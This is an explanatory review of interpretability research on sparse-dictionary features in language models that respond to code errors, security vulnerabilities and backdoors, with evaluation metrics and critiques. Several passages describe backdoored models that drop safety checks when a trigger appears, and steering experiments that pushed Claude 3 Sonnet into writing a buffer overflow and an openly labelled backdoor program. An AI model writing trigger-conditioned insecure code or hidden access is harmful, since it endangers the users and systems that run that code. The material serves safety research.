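# Bug, vulnerability and backdoor features in sparse dictionaries of language models

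## What is a dictionary feature, and what would show that it stands for a bug?

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that lets researchers write a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few parts. A feature is one of these directions, together with a number for how strongly a given piece of text activates it. Many features respond to recognisable subjects, such as a famous bridge or a particular language. Researchers have also reported features that respond to faulty program code, insecure code and talk of backdoors. Such a feature could warn a programmer about faults in code that a model has just written if it responds to the faults themselves, but it would be much less useful if it responds only to words that tend to appear near them.

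### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running vector at each token, the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for inspecting and editing models, write one layer's work as two additions:

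x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token alone. Both add their output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is a sum of what the earlier layers added, and it makes sense to ask what its parts are.

It is hard to find those parts by looking at the individual numbers in the vector, because one number often takes part in many unrelated concepts. A likely reason is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. One network had only two dimensions for five features. When the features were present most of the time, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it represented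 all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions that are not quite at right angles overlap, so activity in one looks like slight activity in its neighbours. This interference can stay low in a space with thousands of dimensions, which has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this carries over to real models.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on a finished model's activations in order to undo the superposition. It has two halves. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the active features. In a slightly simplified version of the formulas that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used:

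fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

Here x is the activation vector, fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for that feature, dᵢ is the feature's direction (of length one), and the b's and c are learned constants. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Training then makes this quantity as small as it can:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

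The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activation, which drives most features to zero on any one token. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss. A common variant, JumpReLU, sets all values below a learned positive threshold to zero, whereas ReLU does this only to negative values. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) combined JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features, because a penalty on the sum of their activations also weakens the features that should be active.

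An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the dictionary four features, with all constants at zero:

| Feature | Direction d | Encoder weights e |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.75, 0) |
| Undefined variable name | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.25, 0) |
| French text | (0, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Recipes | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |

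The activation vector at some token is (6, 4, 0.5). The encoder gives 6 − 3 = 3 for Python code and 1.25 × 4 = 5 for the undefined name. It gives −4 for French and −3.2 for recipes, which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (6, 4, 0), so the two active features reconstruct everything except the 0.5 in the last coordinate, which is the reconstruction error. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.05.

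Real dictionaries leave more of the activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. So when nobody can find a feature for some kind of bug, the dictionary may have missed something that the model does represent.

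This training uses no bug labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. To train an ordinary linear probe, a researcher runs a model on labeled examples, such as buggy and correct programs, records the full activation vector x for each, and fits weights w and a bias b so that w · x + b is high for the buggy ones. A concept vector is simpler to compute. It can be, for example, the mean activation on insecure code minus the mean activation on secure code. Neither method needs a dictionary. Dictionary features are labeled only after training, when somebody looks at what a feature responds to and names it.

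### Bugs, vulnerabilities and two kinds of backdoor

A bug is an error that makes a program fail or give a wrong result, such as a loop that should add up a whole list but starts at the second item. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. For example, if a login page pastes the visitor's text straight into a database query, a crafted entry can return everybody's records. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue that gives each kind of flaw a CWE number, lists this one as CWE-89, SQL injection. The login page may pass every test its programmer wrote, so a feature that activates on code with wrong output may not activate on vulnerable code.

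The word "backdoor" has two meanings. A code backdoor is program code that gives someone hidden access, such as a password check that also accepts one fixed string for every account. A backdoored model is a language model that someone has trained to behave differently when a trigger appears in its input. For example, it might write sound code on ordinary prompts but leave out the safety checks when a comment contains a certain odd phrase. A code backdoor is in text that the model reads or writes, so a feature can respond to it. A model's own backdoor is in its weights, and its output may look normal until the trigger appears. A feature that fires on secret passwords in code is therefore no evidence that the model itself is backdoored. Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about features for deception, which do not by themselves show that a model lies.

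### Four claims, each with its own test

"This model has a bug feature" can mean that the feature fires on errors, that it fires only on errors, that it fires on most errors, or that it changes what the model does. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

The easiest claim to support is that a feature fires on errors. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and read them or ask another language model to describe what they have in common. Most features get their names this way, including the one in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme. These passages are useful for generating a hypothesis, but they are a selected sample, and a fluent description of them is easy to produce. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained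 and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a related concern. If the usual automatic scores cannot separate a trained network from a random one, a good score is weak evidence that the network has learned the concept in the label.

A bug feature is specific if it fires *only* on errors. Templeton and colleagues tested specificity for a few features with simple interpretations. For each feature, they drew about 1,000 passages that activated it and had a stronger model grade how well each passage matched the feature's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label well and weak ones less so. This use of "specificity" is closer to precision, defined below, than to the medical meaning, which is the share of healthy people whom a test clears. For a supposed bug feature, the informative test cases are correct programs with surface cues that often accompany errors,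 such as error-handling code, a comment with the word "fix", or unusual length. The cleanest test uses a minimal pair, two programs that differ only in whether the error is present.

Sensitivity, how reliably the feature fires when it should, is harder to measure, because activation examples include only text on which the feature fired. To estimate it, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gathered 15 passages that activate each feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. In a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 82 of the 1,347 features that scored as highly interpretable fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations do not seem to explain the misses, since blinded human judges rated 79% of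 the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine ones.

Average sensitivity was lower in bigger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million. One known cause of poor sensitivity is absorption, where a broad feature such as "math" fails to fire because a narrower one such as "algebra" fires in its place. A general bug feature could easily miss a division by zero for the same reason, and Templeton and colleagues suspected that there are many features, each covering some kinds of code error.

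This is only partly reassuring about bugs, for two reasons. First, Tian and colleagues kept only features that still fire on short snippets, with ten tokens on either side, and many bugs are visible only by comparing distant lines. Second, they measured sensitivity against a feature's own examples, so a feature that fires on every misspelled variable and nothing else would score perfectly but still miss most of what programmers call bugs. Detecting those misses requires programs with known errors and a way to score the feature on them.

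### Keeping score

A feature's activation is a number, so anyone who uses it as a detector has to choose a threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Precision is then the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of errors caught. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen buggy program a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

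Precision depends heavily on how common bugs are in the test set. A detector might catch 90% of buggy programs and raise a false alarm on 10% of correct ones. If half of 1,000 programs are buggy, it raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 0.90. If only 50 are buggy, it raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, and its precision drops to 0.32.

F1 has a nastier problem. Consider a detector that ignores the program and always answers "buggy". It misses nothing, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals p, the share of programs that are buggy. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p):

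| Share of programs that are buggy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 1 | 1.4 / 1.7 = 0.82 |

Its AUROC is 0.5 in both rows, since every program gets the same score.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that predict whether the model's own answer to a Python exercise will fail. Their best error-predicting feature had a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.821, which they call reliable. A detector that labels every answer "buggy" reaches the same F1 when just under 70% of the answers are wrong. Without the failure rate, the F1 is therefore weak evidence that the feature detects errors, and the AUROC of about 0.6 suggests the feature is only modestly better than guessing.

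### Does the feature do anything?

A feature that detects bugs very accurately might still have no effect on what the model writes next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a causal claim requires changing the feature and measuring what happens. The usual method is clamping, which fixes one feature's activation at a chosen value while the model runs. Ablation clamps it at zero. Clamping is a form of steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations. In the invented example above, clamping the undefined-name feature at 10 instead of 5 adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the stream and moves it from (6, 4, 0.5) to (9, 8, 0.5), provided the researcher keeps the part that the dictionary failed to explain.

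Correlations do not reliably predict the effect of changing a feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a small counterexample in which two coordinates of the activation always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, yet changing that coordinate alone does not change the output. Because the two coordinates never differ on ordinary text, no amount of it would reveal the mistake.

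The mistake is common in practice. Across four pairs of model and dictionary, Guo and colleagues ablated single features and checked whether the output rose or fell as predicted. Predictions from the model's own gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, had the right sign in 91–97% of the cases where the output changed. Predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and because the probe read only the last token, where many of the features never fire. The tasks, such as capitals, antonyms and simple sums, included no program code, but the argument about coordinates that move together does not depend on the subject.

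Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how well each reflects the tokens that activate it and how well it promotes its associated tokens in the output. Few features scored high on both. Features in the early layers mostly followed the input, and those in the last third mostly drove the output. One early feature activated on the word "primary", but when the researchers strongly amplified it, the model repeatedly wrote "school". Steering worked two to three times better after they discarded features with little effect on the output.

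So a feature that fails to steer the model may still be a good bug detector, and a feature that makes a model write broken code may not help find bugs. Tahimic and Cheng found that steering strongly enough with even a control feature, one unrelated to correctness, wrecked the model's code, so a steering result is informative only when compared with the effect of an unrelated feature at the same strength.

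## Which bug, unsafe-code and backdoor features have been found, and what do they do?

The best-known examples are three code-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton and colleagues described in May 2024. One fires on errors, one on security vulnerabilities and one on discussions of backdoors. The researchers looked at what activates each feature and also set it to unusual values to see how the model's output changed.

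### Finding three features among millions

Templeton and colleagues trained their three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose it because it took relatively little compute to work with and they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract features. A label such as 1M/1013764 gives the dictionary (here the one with about a million features) and the feature's number in it. The error and vulnerability features come from the smallest dictionary, and the backdoor feature comes from the largest.

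There were millions of features, too many to read through, so the researchers searched for particular ones. Often they wrote a few prompts on a subject, kept the features that fired on all of them, and discarded those that also fired on contrasting prompts. To find the vulnerability feature, they fitted a linear classifier to the feature activations on a small set of programs labeled secure or vulnerable, then looked for features that distinguished the two groups. They used this experiment only to find the feature. It could also have measured how often the feature is right about vulnerable code, but they report no accuracy for the feature or the classifier.

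They also measured how complete their dictionaries were, using subjects that are easier to count than bugs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reached roughly one divided by the number of features that ever fire. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such features, so its threshold was roughly one mention per 12 million tokens.

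If the same holds for code, a dictionary will have a feature for undefined variables long before it has one for an obscure mistake in checking certificates. The model may still represent the obscure mistake through a combination of broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

### What makes the code-error feature fire

Templeton and colleagues looked at code because it is possible to say precisely whether a program is correct. They began with a short Python function that should add two numbers, called left and right, but returns left + rihgt. Feature 1M/1013764 fires almost continuously once the misspelled name appears. They then varied the error, the language and the setting. The middle column below follows from the rules of each language:

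| Text given to the model | What happens if it runs | Does the feature fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Python function that returns left + rihgt | Python stops with an undefined-name error | Yes |
| The same typo in C | The compiler rejects the program | Yes |
| The same typo in Scheme | An error appears when the function runs | Yes |
| English directions with "turn rihgt" | Not a program | No |
| 1 / 0 in Python | Python stops with a division error | Yes |
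| Python call that asks for a message to print −1 times | Nothing prints, and no error appears | Yes |

The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors. The English example rules out a general typo detector, and the division by zero, which contains no typo, shows that the feature doesn't just detect typos in code. Other passages that activate it contain array overflows, assertions of false statements such as 1==2, function calls with a string where an integer belongs, attempts to add a string to an integer, writes to a null pointer (an address that points nowhere), and programs that exit with a nonzero error code. The feature was the only concrete case the researchers had found of an abstract code feature that spans quite different programming languages.

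Most of these mistakes tend to end in a crash or an error message, so the feature might stand for either "this code is wrong" or "an error report is about to follow". The evidence is mixed. Printing a message −1 times raises no error in Python, which fits "this code is wrong" better. A nonzero exit code is often the proper way for a program to report bad input, which fits "an error report is about to follow". A subtler bug, such as a loop that skips the first item and returns a slightly wrong total, would help to separate the two, but the researchers' list includes none.

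### Forcing the code-error feature up and down

Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at every token to see whether it affects the output. They express clamping values as multiples of the feature's highest activation in the dictionary's training data.

The first prompt was an interactive Python session in which the add function is correct and the user calls add(1, 2). With the feature set to 3 times its maximum, the model continued the session with an error message. The message had the standard form but made no sense, since according to it Python cannot add an integer to an integer.

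They then used the version with the typo and clamped the feature at −5 times its maximum. The model had correctly predicted an undefined-name error without steering, but with steering it gave the output as 3, which would have been right without the typo. When they added ">>>", Python's symbol for a new line of input, to the end of the prompt, the steered model rewrote the function with the typo corrected and then called it.

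This repair is the most striking result, but also the least reliable. The researchers describe it as sensitive to the details of the prompt. The correct name also appears in the function's first line, so the model had little to work out. Still, merely making the model less likely to print error messages would not obviously lead to a corrected function, so the repair is some evidence for the "this code is wrong" interpretation.

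A clamp at −5 is easy to misread as a thorough way of switching the feature off. Feature activations are never negative on an ordinary run, so switching it off means clamping it at zero. Let m be the feature's maximum activation and d its direction, and suppose that the feature is at its maximum on the typo. Then

clamping at 0 changes the residual stream by −m d

clamping at −5m changes the residual stream by −6m d

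Five-sixths of the push therefore goes beyond removing the feature, and the share is larger where the feature was less active to begin with. The experiment shows that a strong push against this direction stops the model from detecting the bug, but not whether detection depends on the feature. Clamping the feature at zero would have tested that more directly.

Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp features outside their natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature normally fires together with several related ones, while clamping changes only one of them. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum and chose whichever strength worked for that feature. Values around 100 times the maximum typically reduced the output to nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

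Another feature from the same dictionary, 1M/697189, makes it more plausible that features at this depth can follow what code does. It fires on the name of a function that adds its inputs. The feature fired on "bar" when the researchers defined that function with a plus sign but not when they defined it with a multiplication sign, so the name alone cannot explain the difference. It also fired when "bar" only called another function that adds. When the researchers clamped the feature at 5 times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of multiplying 1 by 2 and explained that the function returns a sum. These tests don't concern bugs, but they are a stricter test of meaning than most of those in the table above.

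### The unsafe-code feature and a missing byte

Templeton and colleagues found a feature, 1M/570621, that fires on code with security vulnerabilities and on general discussion of vulnerabilities. It also fires on images of people getting past security measures, even though they trained their dictionaries on text alone. The same dictionary has a separate feature, 1M/598678, for the word "vulnerability" in its security sense.

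To test what the unsafe-code feature does, the researchers clamped it at 5 times its maximum while the model wrote a short program in C. The program copies the text "Hello, World!" into a newly reserved block of memory and prints it. C stores a text as its characters followed by a zero byte that marks the end, so the program has to reserve room for that byte too:

1. "Hello, World!" has 13 characters, and the function strlen, which leaves out the zero byte, returns 13.
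2. The function strcpy copies the zero byte along with the characters, so it writes 14 bytes.
3. The unsteered model wrote malloc(strlen(str1) + 1), which reserves 14 bytes, and the text fits.
4. The steered model wrote malloc(strlen(str1)), which reserves 13 bytes, and the last byte lands outside the block.

This is a realistic buffer overflow. Memory allocators tend to round sizes up, so the program would usually still print its greeting, and a casual test would not catch the mistake. In a larger program where an attacker controls the text, writing past the end of a block can be exploitable. The steered model also left out the call to `free`, which releases the memory. Leaving it out is harmless in a program that is about to end, but a program that runs for months would slowly use up memory.

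Steering could have produced this program by making the model write shorter or sloppier code in general, rather than insecure code specifically. The steered program differs from the unsteered one only in lacking the "+ 1", the call to free, and the line break after the printed text, and the line break has nothing to do with security. Clamping an unrelated feature at the same strength would help to tell the two explanations apart, as would a task in which the insecure version is longer.

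### The backdoor feature

The third feature, 34M/1385669, fires on discussions of backdoors in code. Templeton and colleagues found that it also responds to images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (devices or programs that secretly record what somebody types) and jewellery with a USB drive inside. These objects all give somebody secret access to something, often while looking harmless, so the feature seems to cover more than code. The researchers chose the images by hand, so the examples show the range of things that can activate the feature, but not how reliably they do so.

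They found the response to images encouraging because the features still fired on related subjects, even though activations from images are very different from anything in the dictionary's training data. That would matter for safety work, which has to cope with situations absent from the training data.

When the researchers clamped the backdoor feature, the model wrote a program that gives an outsider access to the machine. The program's comments and variable names openly identified it as a backdoor, which someone trying to hide access in a real product would not do. The output fits a feature that brings up the subject of backdoors, which matches its label in the paper.

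So the experiment does not show whether the feature would fire on a disguised backdoor, such as a login check that accepts one extra password and has no telltale names or comments. This case matters most to anyone checking code for backdoors.

### How far the examples go

Templeton and colleagues present an output, or a short description of one, for each of these interventions, but they give no success rates. The unsafe-code feature might cause an overflow in nine runs out of ten or in only one. They also do not report how often the unsteered model makes the same mistake, and a success rate would be hard to interpret without that baseline.

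They did not publish a control in which they pushed the model equally hard in a random direction. The closest comparison is in their appendix, where they took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked and tried to get the same effect without the dictionary. For each case, they took a few examples with the concept and a few without it, often just one or two, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token. They then added multiples of this difference to the model's activations, tuning the multiple by hand. This worked about as well as the feature in two cases. In the other five, including code errors, only the feature steered the model usefully.

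This is some evidence that the direction of the code-error feature matters, since pushing the model in another direction derived from examples of errors did not work. But the comparison favours features, because the researchers included only cases where features had already succeeded. They expected that vectors computed from more examples might work as well or better.

The evidence about activation also has gaps. The researchers graded specificity in detail for four features, which concern the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, but they published no such grades for the three code features. They made only a basic check of sensitivity, confirming that the bridge feature fires on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. An equivalent test for the code-error feature would take a large set of programs with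 known errors and count how many activate it. The published examples are nearly all hits, so they don't show the number of misses.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that many of the features seem plausibly useful for safety, but that their work does not show that any of them are. They were also not surprised that such features exist, given how much text about these subjects the model was trained on.

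Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, was harsher. Casper had predicted what the paper would do and scored it against those predictions. For each result he had given probability p, the paper gained 1 − p points if it achieved the result and lost p points if it didn't. A paper that did as well as he expected would average zero, and this one scored −0.74. Casper saw good science in it, but also "cherry-picked proofs of concept", and no demonstration that sparse autoencoders can compete with other tools for diagnosing and debugging models. A commenter on *EIS XIII* was content with Anthropic establishing one kind of robustness first and leaving the others for later, and noted that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but could not have done the scaling.

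Extracting interpretable features from a commercial model was an open problem in early 2024. A few good examples were enough to show that it could be done, but not that the features are useful for finding bugs. Python reports the misspelled variable as soon as somebody runs the function, so a programmer has not yet learned anything new from a feature that fires on it.

### Naming a feature after its strongest activations

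Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, especially liked the code-error feature but objected to naming features after the passages that activate them most strongly, because these can be a small, untypical minority. Aizi compared the practice to calling water "the drowning liquid". Aizi estimated by eye from the published graph that fewer than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are strong enough to fit its name. According to the grades that Templeton's team collected, the median passage that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge.

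Suppose the code-error feature behaves like the bridge feature, firing on 1,000 tokens, 100 of them strongly, and only the strong activations mark real errors. An alarm triggered by any activation would then have a precision of 0.10. A higher threshold could raise the precision to nearly 1, but the alarm would miss any error that activates the feature only weakly or not at all. Aizi concluded that shutting the model down whenever the code-error feature fires too much would raise too many false alarms, and that a higher threshold would let some errors through.

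This conclusion rests on an analogy with the bridge feature, whose graph Aizi read. Templeton's team published no such graph for the code-error feature, whose activations could be cleaner or messier. Nobody can choose a sensible threshold without knowing which, so the criticism that this information is missing holds even if the guess about false alarms is wrong.

Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argued that weak activations are less of a concern because strong ones affect the model most, and suggested that a weak activation may reflect low confidence that the concept is present. In the comments under Aizi's post, one of his co-authors on other research agreed that the strongest activations should not define a feature. The co-author added that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, and proposed weighting activations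 by size when judging whether a feature's name fits.

The same co-author also thought that weak activations could matter more in combination. A model might represent a code error through the weak activations of several features with unrelated names, and a person who looks only at strong activations would never notice. As evidence against this, the co-author cited the experiment in which the model ignored the typo, describing it as an ablation of the code-error feature. But the researchers actually clamped the feature at −5 times its maximum, which could outweigh any contribution from other features, so the result does little to rule out the possibility.

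Aizi also doubted that dictionaries find the same features reliably. He took 22 features that the paper lists as relevant to safety in the smallest dictionary and found counterparts for 7 of them among those listed for the largest. The 15 unmatched features included those for the word "vulnerability" and for phishing attacks. A commenter replied that the published lists were not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a proper search of the largest dictionary would find at least some of the missing features. Aizi found this plausible, so the count of 7 is best read as a lower bound. The paper does not report whether the code-error feature has a counterpart in the two larger dictionaries or splits into narrower features there. The "San Francisco" feature did split, into two features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest.

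Later experiments on an open model show how a feature's name can mislead even when its strong activations seem to fit. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the basic experiments of Templeton's team on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries of about 32,000 features for each layer. Much of the replication worked. For example, one coffee feature fired more strongly the closer a sentence came to the subject of coffee, and amplifying it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

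An automatic labeler described a different feature as "references to coffee", but it fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and had the model complete a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, with a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired on the word "exposure" even in a passage about photography. The researchers picked these cases as warnings, so they are weak evidence of how common wrong labels are.

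The funeral sentence is a good model for testing a bug feature, since it distinguishes a feature for coffee from a feature for "coff". Steering with a prompt about drinks might well have seemed to confirm the coffee label, because both features would have much the same effect there. Most published tests of the code-error feature are like the drinks prompt: a feature for mistakes and a feature for upcoming error messages would both pass them. The test with a misspelled word in English directions is an exception, because a typo detector and a code-error detector should respond to it differently.

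### Newer dictionaries

Only Anthropic could run these experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, because its weights are private. Researchers have since released large collections of dictionaries for open models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 for Google's Gemma models, Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 and Qwen-Scope for Alibaba's Qwen models. It also adds a collection for three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

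Their demonstration concerns refusal, not bugs. They recorded which features fire while a model refuses a request for help with hacking, then used such features to make the model refuse other requests, including harmless ones. This shows that the dictionaries contain features that can change behaviour, but it does not identify a newer counterpart to the code-error feature.

A good successor may be harder to find in such a collection. For the smallest Qwen3 model, He and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, far fewer than the million in the smallest dictionary for Claude. If coverage depends on dictionary size as Templeton's team found, only fairly common concepts will get their own features. He and colleagues also trained the dictionaries on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and a dictionary can learn only from its training data. One commenter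 on Aizi's post had trained a dictionary purely on chess data and found only chess features.

None of these newer collections has yet been shown to contain a code-error feature that would pass the tests Templeton's team ran on 1M/1013764. Tahimic and Cheng's error-predicting feature has the kind of scores that the Claude feature lacks, but those scores are much less impressive than a model repairing a function on command. No one knows whether the Claude feature would have scored any better on a large set of ordinary programs.

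## Do such features carry over from one programming language to another?

The best-known evidence that a bug feature works across languages is the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which fired on the same typo in Python, C and Scheme. This evidence is limited because it covers only one typo in three languages. Later studies measured much more carefully what models share between programming languages, but they mostly examined neurons, attention heads and probes, and properties of code other than bugs.

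### Shared neurons

A neuron is a single unit inside one of the model's feed-forward blocks. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for neurons that belong to one language in two models from Meta, CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used text in English and eleven programming languages (counting HTML as one). For each neuron, they measured how often it is active in each language, rescaled these rates to sum to one, and computed the entropy:

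H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A neuron active almost only on Rust has an entropy near zero, and one equally active in all twelve languages has the highest possible entropy. They then set the low-entropy neurons for one language to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language.

In Llama 3.1, this usually hurt the intended language most. But for C# and Java the damage spread more evenly across languages, so they seem to share most of their neurons with others. In CodeLlama, whose later training was mostly on code, the method found clearly effective neurons only for English.

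In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) doubt that entropy finds the right neurons. When they used it to select Java neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and switched those neurons off, the model got slightly better at writing Java. They instead scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient, which estimates how much the neuron affects the model's predictions. They then measured how many programming exercises the model could solve within three attempts.

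Switching off 315 Go neurons cut the success rate in Go from 35% to 4% but hardly changed it in Python. Switching off Python neurons cut the success rate from 46% to 8% in Python and from 41% to 9% in JavaScript. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switching off the Python neurons hardly affected JavaScript, so the overlap between two languages can depend on the model.

Yin and colleagues also found about 12,000 neurons in Llama 3.1, under 1% of the total, that were highly active in all five languages they studied. With these neurons removed, the model solved nothing in any language. Removing the same number of random neurons cut performance by 54–77%. The shared neurons therefore matter more than random ones, but much of the collapse may come from removing so many neurons, which makes the result weaker evidence for a shared core.

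Shared neurons also don't imply shared features. Because of superposition, the same neuron could help represent one concept in Python and an unrelated one in Java. Conversely, a Python neuron and a Java neuron could both write to the same direction in the residual stream, and a dictionary could then have one feature for both languages.

Whole-layer activations are a little closer to a dictionary's input. Yin and colleagues averaged a model's activations over each program and compared versions of the same function in different languages. The activations were most similar in the middle layers, around 8–15 in Llama 3.1 8B. In those layers, a linear probe was also least accurate at identifying the grammatical role of individual tokens.

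This fits the idea that the middle layers represent what a program does more than how it is written in a particular language. But it is weak evidence about bugs, because a correct function and a copy with one wrong operator would probably also have very similar averages. A measure that scores translations as nearly the same could therefore miss the bug.

### Variable types

A more specific case is the type of a variable, such as integer or string. *TypeProbe* (2026) cites a finding that nearly 94% of compilation errors in model-written TypeScript come from failed type checks.

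In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025) looked for attention heads that carry a variable's type to its name. Attention heads are the parts of an attention block that move information between tokens. The researchers generated small programs in Python, Java and Go, and kept a head only if the variable's name attended most strongly to its type in every example in all three languages. Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B each had such heads, even though the three languages write declarations differently.

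They then trained probes to predict the type from the residual stream in one language and tested them in the others. These probes had a hidden layer, so they were more flexible than linear probes. In Llama 2 and GPT-J, accuracy in the languages a probe wasn't trained on was 95–100%. In Pythia it was 72–99%, and lowest for a probe trained on Go and tested on Java.

When North and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the Java-trained probes still got 85–98% on Java, but only 25–45% on Python. So the residual stream also contains type information that is specific to Java, and a detector tested only on Java might be using it. They don't report what happens when they switch off other heads instead, so it is hard to know how much of the drop is due to these heads in particular.

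Steering gives causal evidence of a different sort. Lucchetti and Guha, in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024), computed concept vectors that correct a model's wrong type predictions. In StarCoderBase-1B, vectors from TypeScript worked nearly as well on Python as Python's own did, and vice versa. The transfer varied with the kind of edit behind the wrong predictions, as Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*

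None of this involves dictionary features, and representing types is different from representing type errors. A type error is a mismatch between a value's type and its use, and languages differ in which mismatches they allow. A model could therefore represent types the same way in every language but still need separate knowledge of what counts as a mistake in each.

### Dictionary features across four languages

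The study by Vasson and colleagues comes closest to addressing this question because it measures single dictionary features in several programming languages. It concerns eleven variable roles. For example, a "stepper" moves through predictable values (like a loop counter), a "gatherer" accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. A variable's role depends on what the program does with it, so these roles are a reasonable stand-in for the kind of property a bug feature would have to track.

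The researchers labeled variables automatically, then paired each variable that had a given role with a similar variable in the same language that lacked it. The test set had 4,238 pairs in C, C++, JavaScript and Python. They used public dictionaries for five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and chose the best single feature for each role and layer.

| Detector | AUROC, range over the five models |
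|---|---|
| Best single feature | 0.72–0.78 |
| Probe on 64 features | 0.85–0.88 |
| Linear probe on the full activations | 0.91 |

Single features carry some information about roles, but not much. For the most-wanted holder role, a classifier that saw only short character sequences from the code did better than the single feature.

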